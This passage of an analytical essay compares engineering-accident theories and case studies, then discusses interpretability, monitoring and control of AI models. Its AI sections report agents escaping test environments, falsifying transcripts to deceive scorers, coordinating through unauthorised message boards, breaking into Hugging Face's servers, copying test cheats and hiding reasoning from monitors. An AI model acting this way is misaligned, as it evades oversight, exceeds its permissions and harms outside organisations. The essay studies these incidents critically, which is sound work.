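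Perrow's theory is hard to test. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Yet airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining comes fairly low on his scale but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. To the extent that he did, the theory can't be proved wrong, because a system with few accidents would count as simple or loosely coupled.

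### Organisations with good records

In the 1980s, researchers in California looked instead at organisations that did dangerous work but seldom had disasters: air traffic control, the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, and US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that no one on or off a carrier can know every task needed to fly its aircraft safely. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months, and many of its members are around 20 years old.

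The researchers thought that the constant turnover helped, because everyone was always teaching or learning and nobody had time to become complacent. The Navy also kept some things simple. Crew members set and checked by hand the cables that catch landing aircraft. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if something looked wrong, and the Navy didn't punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later emphasised similar habits in other organisations, such as treating small failures as warnings.

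An aircraft carrier is like the Boeing 757, which a group could design though no single person could. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that such organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. They are therefore evidence that people can divide up the understanding a system requires, but they don't show that people can safely run a system no one understands.

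Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think the carriers and air traffic control aren't tightly coupled either. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. A sailor can safely stop a landing because there is little other traffic at sea. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

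Leveson and colleagues also object that both schools assume accidents begin when something breaks. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, which produced a brief, normal signal. The software registered the signal as a landing and switched off the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had failed to consider how the parts would affect each other.

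In Leveson's view, accidents aren't inevitable across any whole industry, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled to make each system. They can simplify it, separate its parts or limit the damage if it fails. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. This is a good answer to Perrow, but the paper concedes that riskier designs are often more efficient. Organisations also use systems before they fully understand them. The Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could contribute to the loss of the craft, and at any time NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. When a piece of foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003, engineers had known for two decades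 that the tank shed foam but didn't fully understand why.

### Operators who have lost the skill

Designers often expect a human operator to take over when a system goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this may not work. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including dealing with emergencies.

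An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant has had little practice running it. In an emergency, he may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the plant is still malfunctioning or he has made a mistake. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get that feel. Even a well-motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The automatic controls may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides it until they can no longer do so.

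Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them practice on simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most reliable automated systems may therefore need the most expensive training, because their operators almost never get to intervene. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

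Training can't help with failures that take only a few seconds, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't provide an automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, "the process should not be built". Perrow's conclusion is similar, but Bainbridge's depends on how fast a failure happens, which engineers can often estimate, rather than on whether they can foresee its cause.

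Five failures since the 1980s are documented well enough to test these ideas. The questions in each case are whether anyone understood the relevant part of the system beforehand, whether anyone could have acted in time, and whether anyone could explain the failure afterwards.

### The Therac-25

AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, made a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. It could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. On the previous model, separate electrical and mechanical safeguards kept the beam from turning on when the machine was in an unsafe state. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mainly on software for this, and its 1983 safety analysis left out programming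 errors.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died of complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, AECL, kept insisting that overdoses were impossible. In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients, although it had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer.

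A month later, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electron, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. It also reported that the dose had been too low. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed a key to continue. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of 180. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door.

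In April the same thing happened to another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could make the message appear at will, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not register changes to the treatment. If she corrected the entry within those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

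The last overdose, at Yakima in 1987, had a different cause. While an operator was setting up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter could go no higher than 255, so every 256th time it went back to zero and the software skipped the check. A tester pressing the "set" button at random moments would have needed more than 750 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding this fault.

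Hager explained the Tyler accidents within days of the second one, but this was ten months after the first of the six overdoses. Nobody could ever determine which software errors had caused three of them.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. At 2.32 p.m. one firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, tied to another share index, the S&P 500. Its program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

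Under this rule, the program would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 10,000, and 4,500 after a minute in which they exchanged 50,000. This makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders rapidly pass the same contracts among themselves, so the program could sell fastest when hardly anyone wanted to keep what it sold. Traders who profit from price differences then spread the fall in prices from one market to the next. The fall ended after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

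The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a fuller report after nearly five months. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The explanation was still incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

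This case fits Perrow's theory best. The firm knew what its program would do, and other traders knew their own programs, but nobody knew how the programs would affect each other.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The cause was a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It split a customer's order into many small ones and counted the shares as they traded, so that it could stop once the order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counting code elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

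In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

People at Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally didn't read such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw an enormous number of shares piling up in one account, but no automatic limit stopped the orders. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven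 servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too.

Knight's staff would have done better to disconnect the system before trying to diagnose it, but the company had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The SEC found that the accident might not have happened if a second technician had checked the installation.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's security software runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company released an update that left more than 8 million computers crashing and restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update instructed the software to examine 21 inputs, but the software received only 20. When it tried to read the missing input, it accessed memory it wasn't supposed to use, and Windows crashed. A program that checked updates had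 approved this one because it had also been designed for 21 inputs, and nobody had run a test that would have revealed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99 per cent of the affected software was running again by 29 July. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) appeared on 6 August, 18 days after the failure.

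If the company had updated a few thousand computers first, it could have seen them crash and stopped the update. The tight coupling therefore resulted from how the company chose to send out updates.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12.32 on 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain began disconnecting from the grid. About 90 seconds later, mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, as Digital Substation reported.

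The voltage rose too high. Some power stations help hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. But power stations also disconnect automatically at high voltage to protect their equipment. When a station that was absorbing reactive power disconnected, the voltage could rise further and cause others to disconnect. In the preceding half hour, control-room staff had taken steps to reduce oscillations in the grid, which worked but also raised the voltage.

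ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, investigated the blackout of 28 April 2025 for almost eleven months. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) attributes it to a combination of many factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and different practices for regulating voltage. Engineers already knew that high voltage can cause disconnections, but according to the report, this was the first blackout in the continental European grid to involve rising voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators.

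### Explained, but too late

| Case | Understood beforehand? | Time to act? | Explained afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therac-25** | Nobody knew about the software faults. The danger of a misplaced turntable was well known. | Not during an overdose, but AECL had months between accidents. | Partly. The first explanation came after ten months, and three overdoses remain unexplained. |
| **Flash crash** | Firms knew their own programs but not how they would interact. | Very little for people. An automatic pause worked. | Mostly, in about five months. |
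| **Knight Capital** | The old function was simple, but nobody had checked whether it still worked. | Yes. Warnings began 89 minutes before trading, which then went on for 45. | Yes, in an SEC order 14 months later. |
| **CrowdStrike** | People could have found the mismatch in the code, but nobody did. | Not once a computer had crashed. A gradual release would have given people time. | Yes, in 18 days. |
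| **Iberian blackout** | Engineers knew the mechanism but didn't foresee this combination. | Not in the last 90 seconds, but possibly in the half hour before. | Yes, in almost eleven months. |

None of these failures was beyond human understanding in principle. Even the Therac-25 overdoses that remain unexplained may be so because of poor records, since a hospital had disabled the treatment printout in one case and AECL didn't investigate at the time. No one understood these systems, but only in the sense that no one worked out in time what was happening. It also helped investigators that people had written the rules these systems followed, which isn't true of a neural network.

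Being able to explain these failures afterwards doesn't mean anybody could have predicted them. An investigator works backwards from one known outcome, while a designer has to consider every combination of events that might matter. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Perrow's main point still holds, because a combination that is easy to understand once somebody points it out can be almost impossible to find beforehand.

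But most of these accidents could have been prevented without finding the fault first. In February 1987 an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that it was impossible for the agency to find every way the Therac-25's software could fail. The FDA therefore insisted on a hardware safeguard that would keep the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong place, whatever the software did. A firm-wide trading limit would have given Knight the same kind of protection.

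A power grid is harder to protect because switching it off is what people are trying to avoid. They can still limit the damage, as Spanish hospitals did by running on their own generators, which are lifeboats in Leveson's sense. Perrow's advice not to build is strongest for systems where engineers can provide neither a safe way to stop nor a lifeboat.

I think these accidents should worry us even if they mostly show carelessness rather than machines that nobody can control. AECL left out hardware safeguards that its earlier machines had. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data, and it responded by guarding against that particular mistake. If we can expect companies to skip precautions that take time or money, they may fail to control even systems that can be controlled.

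### What the accident reports leave out

We can't infer from these five cases what proportion of accidents people eventually explain. Each was seriously investigated, and investigators publish long reports mainly when they have findings. Many other failures never reach investigators. According to a US government study that Leveson and Turner cite, the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

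The cases also don't show how often such systems fail. The Therac-25 at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. If nine out of ten systems were tightly coupled, finding that nine out of ten disasters occurred in them would be no evidence against tight coupling.

Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite problem, because it began with organisations that had good safety records. Aircraft carriers may do well because they train constantly, but organisations with terrible records might train just as hard. The good records are also disputed. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers, counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and hadn't. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organisation still in business would pass this test, and that carrier landings have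 a relatively high accident rate.

A fairer test would be to classify systems by their design before looking at their accident records, and then compare accidents per flight, treatment or trade. Perrow accepted that his theory needed testing on systems he hadn't used to develop it.

Operation without accidents can also reveal faults, if somebody looks. The Tyler fault was also in the software of the Therac-20, the earlier machine that still had hardware safeguards. Ever since a radiation therapy school in Chicago got its Therac-20, fuses had blown as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and then the problem would disappear for months. After hearing about the deaths in Texas, Frank Borger, a physicist at the school, worked out that the students were triggering the same fault by making unusual corrections at the keyboard.

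## How far current AI systems are understood and controlled

Frank Borger could trace the Therac-20's blown fuses to a particular fault because people had written the machine's software. Nobody writes the contents of a neural network, so its developers need another way to find faults before they cause harm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers must learn to look inside their systems. He admitted that nobody knew precisely why a model produced one word rather than another, or why it occasionally made a mistake. He called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful systems work.

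Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing a model's problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability research to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He worried that even this might be too slow, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

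As of December 2026, nobody has such a scan, and two leading interpretability teams have changed their goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team, which used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, made a similar change over the following year. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now favours work that is likely to make AI safer immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

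This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, whose deadline is still years away. A scan could also be useful without explaining everything, as a hospital MRI is. But neither team now prioritizes the complete explanation that would make a large network as open to inspection as the Therac's code.

### Finding features

In networks that classify pictures, some neurons stood for a single thing, as researchers had once hoped all neurons would. One neuron responded to wheels, and another responded to cars partly by detecting wheels underneath. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each, which researchers call *superposition*.

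A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this mixing. Researchers run a great deal of text through the model and record its *activations*, the numbers that its neurons produce at some chosen stage. They then train a second, simpler network to rebuild each list of activations *h* from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time. In its basic form, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|,

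where *ĥ* is the rebuilt list, *f*ᵢ is how strongly pattern *i* contributes, and λ is a penalty for using many patterns, much like the penalty for extra rules in CORELS. Finally, the researchers, or another AI, read the passages in which each pattern is strongest and give it a name. These patterns are called *features*. One of Anthropic's was "genres of music that express discontent". To check that a feature matters, researchers can strengthen it and see what the model does. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

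Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet contains a billion, Anthropic found about 3 per cent of them, but that total is a guess, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

A newer method does without the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in English and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information. They measured success as

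1 − *E*/*V*,

where *E* is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations and *V* is the error from guessing the average activation every time. The score began at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training, which leaves between a fifth and two fifths of the variation unexplained. That isn't the same as a fifth of the model's behaviour. The missing part might be unimportant, or it might include the reason for a rare and harmful action.

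The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples where the questions had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might include a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check their conclusions by other methods.

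### Tracing an answer

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know how its features affect each other, as well as which ones are active. They work out which earlier features strengthen or weaken later ones, and draw the strongest links in a diagram called a *circuit*. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

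The diagram is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing one feature and seeing whether the answer changes as expected. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that their diagrams gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those diagrams showed only part of what the model was doing.

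Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of verse about a carrot, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line suggested that it already planned to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, worked out how the activations would differ, and added that difference to the model's activations. When the change was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

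So the description had identified something that influenced the rhyme, but the change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences. The researchers suggest that the rest of the plan may lie at other stages of the network or across several words, or that their method rebuilt it imperfectly. A couplet is also a very small task, whereas an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps) may write thousands of words before it does anything harmful. Google DeepMind's team thought that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models and long chains of reasoning.

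### Reading what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person can read it. Nobody can read all of it, so developers usually have a second AI, called a monitor, read the reasoning and actions and flag anything that looks wrong. Monitoring takes much less work than tracing circuits, and it can keep up with an agent on a long task.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its action, and this problem seems to be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. On 2 December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make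 monitoring possible are weakening.

A model can also tamper with the record. In summer 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI using about 1,300 transcripts to investigate agents that had broken out of their test environment. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. The 7 per cent also excludes unaltered transcripts that omit something the model never wrote down.

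Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither word. METR couldn't question the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concludes that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread". His conclusion is partly fair, though he accepts that the tools for reading such an episode are new. Going by the published evidence, investigators relied on what the AI had written about itself when they most needed to know why it had acted as it did.

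### The agents that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an episode that began in May 2026, during the training of a research model that the company didn't plan to release. OpenAI had meant many of the AI agents involved to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but when the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know how significant the messages were. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and about 1,200 of them eventually took part.

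In the tests, agents had to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them seldom gave up, and some looked for the answers on other companies' computers. From 10 July they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

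Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, after agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected the two events the next day. It says its customers' data was not affected.

The break-in was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, some of them for days. They had read about the test online and expected a grader to check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't.

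The agents didn't all behave alike. One wrote that it should not harm outside systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. Other agents called the intrusion unethical and left, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

Control requires both noticing a problem and being able to stop it. OpenAI could stop its agents throughout, but it didn't notice the problem in time. The alarm came 68 days after the first message and nine days after the agents began getting into Hugging Face. As at Knight Capital, there was a warning, but it didn't lead anyone to act. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is less impressive given that OpenAI used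 what it learned from the incident to help the monitor spot this kind of behaviour. But many of the agents' messages were so blunt that a cruder monitor might have caught them too.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

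### From one agent to a thousand

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (2026) that agents which exchange information can produce results that nobody could work out by inspecting any one of them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look only for faults in individual models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators examined individual banks and missed the danger in the system as a whole. Fortunato thinks the European Union's AI Act repeats this error by concentrating on individual models.

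He also expects people to lose control gradually. An agent does a narrow job well, so its owners give it more tools, and as it becomes more reliable they check it less. Each decision may be sensible, but people end up with authority over the agents that they can't use effectively. Companies are also under pressure because investors and governments reward them for more capable and independent agents.

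OpenAI's account supports much of this. Some agents joined the intrusion while others running on the same model refused, so a good deal depended on what each one read on the message board. Many of the company's decisions were also defensible when it made them. It connected the agents to the shared service so they could install software, and it tested them without the usual safeguards to find out what they could do.

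But the individual model had shown warning signs. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that agents had been probing the limits of their environment more and more often, and that unauthorised messages had become more common. Someone who had read those records in June could have predicted trouble, though probably not a large group of agents dividing up the work. Fortunato's essay also describes every step towards the messaging system as individually rational. That seems too generous to the agents, which gained nothing from the break-in, and to a company that left its monitors off.

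Experiments give better evidence about groups because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to about 20,000 agents. One of the tests for each solution was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The results in the table come from several experiments, so only neighbouring rows are directly comparable.

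| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| On a new problem, after an empty record on the first | 32% |
| On a new problem, after an accepted cheat on the first | 70% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

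Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. A company that tested them only on their own would have been badly misled about how they would behave in a team.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the team's record still copied it. A warning from an honest agent helped more if it came early. After reading the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted it.

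Vaid suggests that agents treat "accepted" as permission and also learn a working method from the record. There is good evidence that they treat the label as permission, because many more agents copied the same cheat when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using a *probe*, a simple detector trained on the model's activations. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it may cheat, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference is consistent with the permission explanation, but the margins of error overlap, and most of the experiments used a different model.

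The study supports only limited conclusions. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also did not always spread. In the networks, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent where honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But by the rule for clean records, 84 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 3.5 per cent, and other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than one of OpenAI's.

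### The evidence that control is working

These incidents can make AI agents seem more unruly than they usually are. OpenAI stopped its agents and published an explanation 38 days after its alarm, sooner than investigators explained the flash crash or the Iberian blackout. The agents also lacked many of the protections that customers' systems have. In OpenAI's later tests, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", although he was very worried about future ones.

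Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for serious misbehaviour by Claude. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

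The scan found only four cases in 481 million transcripts, but about 98 per cent of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they are little evidence of what Claude does when it can reach real systems. The scan also relied on one version of Claude to judge others, and may have missed equally serious cases that Claude did not recognise. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cyber safeguards off, and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Neither figure measures how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

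Explanations of AI failures are also less precise than those for older machines. Investigators of the Therac-25 could point to the counter that made the software skip a safety check. OpenAI blames four habits for the Hugging Face incident: cheating on tests, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It believes the communication carried over from training agents to work in teams. This account is plausible and gives the company something to correct, but nobody has shown what in the network produced the habits. It is therefore hard to tell whether retraining has removed them or only made them rarer in the situations OpenAI tests.

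### Predicting without explaining

People can often predict what a system will do without knowing how it works, as the case of aspirin showed. They understand little of the mechanism of current AI models but can predict much of their behaviour. A company can estimate fairly well how often a chatbot will answer a familiar type of question correctly. Vaid could show which changes to a team's record make cheating more or less common without explaining any of the model's weights. Such predictions are enough for many uses. Someone who says that nobody understands these systems may be right about the mechanism but exaggerate how surprising their behaviour is.

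The predictions tend to fail when a model's surroundings change. One model cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone and nearly always after seeing a cheat accepted. OpenAI's research model was far more dangerous without ChatGPT's usual instructions than with them. Neither model's weights had changed. Testers can try more situations, and Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during tests. But a general-purpose model can end up in more situations than anyone can list, which is the difficulty Ashby's law describes.

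A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of its activations sometimes indicated that it believed it was in a test, although it hadn't written so. They couldn't check this directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. But the sign appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Even this partial knowledge of the mechanism improves prediction, because testers can learn from it that a good result may not carry over to real use.

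In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". Anyone reading the transcripts at the time could have acted on that without needing anything subtler. But developers can't count on finding doubts stated so plainly in the next model's transcripts.

### Why METR rated the risk as low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that its models might do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company acknowledged that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, might recognise tests more often, and might change suddenly in their abilities or tendencies as they grow.

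In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

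This review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. The public report is 186 pages long, according to the commentary, but its length doesn't prove that the people who decide whether to use a model understand the danger. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that people who are short of time and have AI to help them write can produce a coherent safety argument that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, challenge it and make predictions from it, and that they also list what they don't understand.

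METR's main reason for reassurance is that models' abilities are limited. Relying on this requires very little understanding of the models, because if a model can't carry out a catastrophe, nobody has to know its goals or how its network works. But someone does have to measure its abilities correctly. The reassurance also lasts only as long as those abilities are limited, and developers are working hard to remove the limits.

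In November METR reviewed a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond what people can manage, and this time Anthropic gave it far more private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

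## When building such a system is permissible

METR rated the risk from Anthropic's models months after the company built them. Anyone deciding whether to build or use an opaque system has to judge the risk beforehand, usually with less information. They also have to know whether they could do wrong by building the system, by using it, or only by letting it hurt someone.

### Building, using and harming

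Using a dangerous system can be wrong even if no one is harmed, just as a driver who speeds through thick fog is at fault even if the road turns out to be empty. Suppose two hospitals install the same untested program for setting insulin doses, and it kills a patient in one but happens to work in the other. Both hospitals took the same risk with people who trusted them. If installing the program were wrong only when someone got hurt, a manager could find out whether it was permissible only by installing it.

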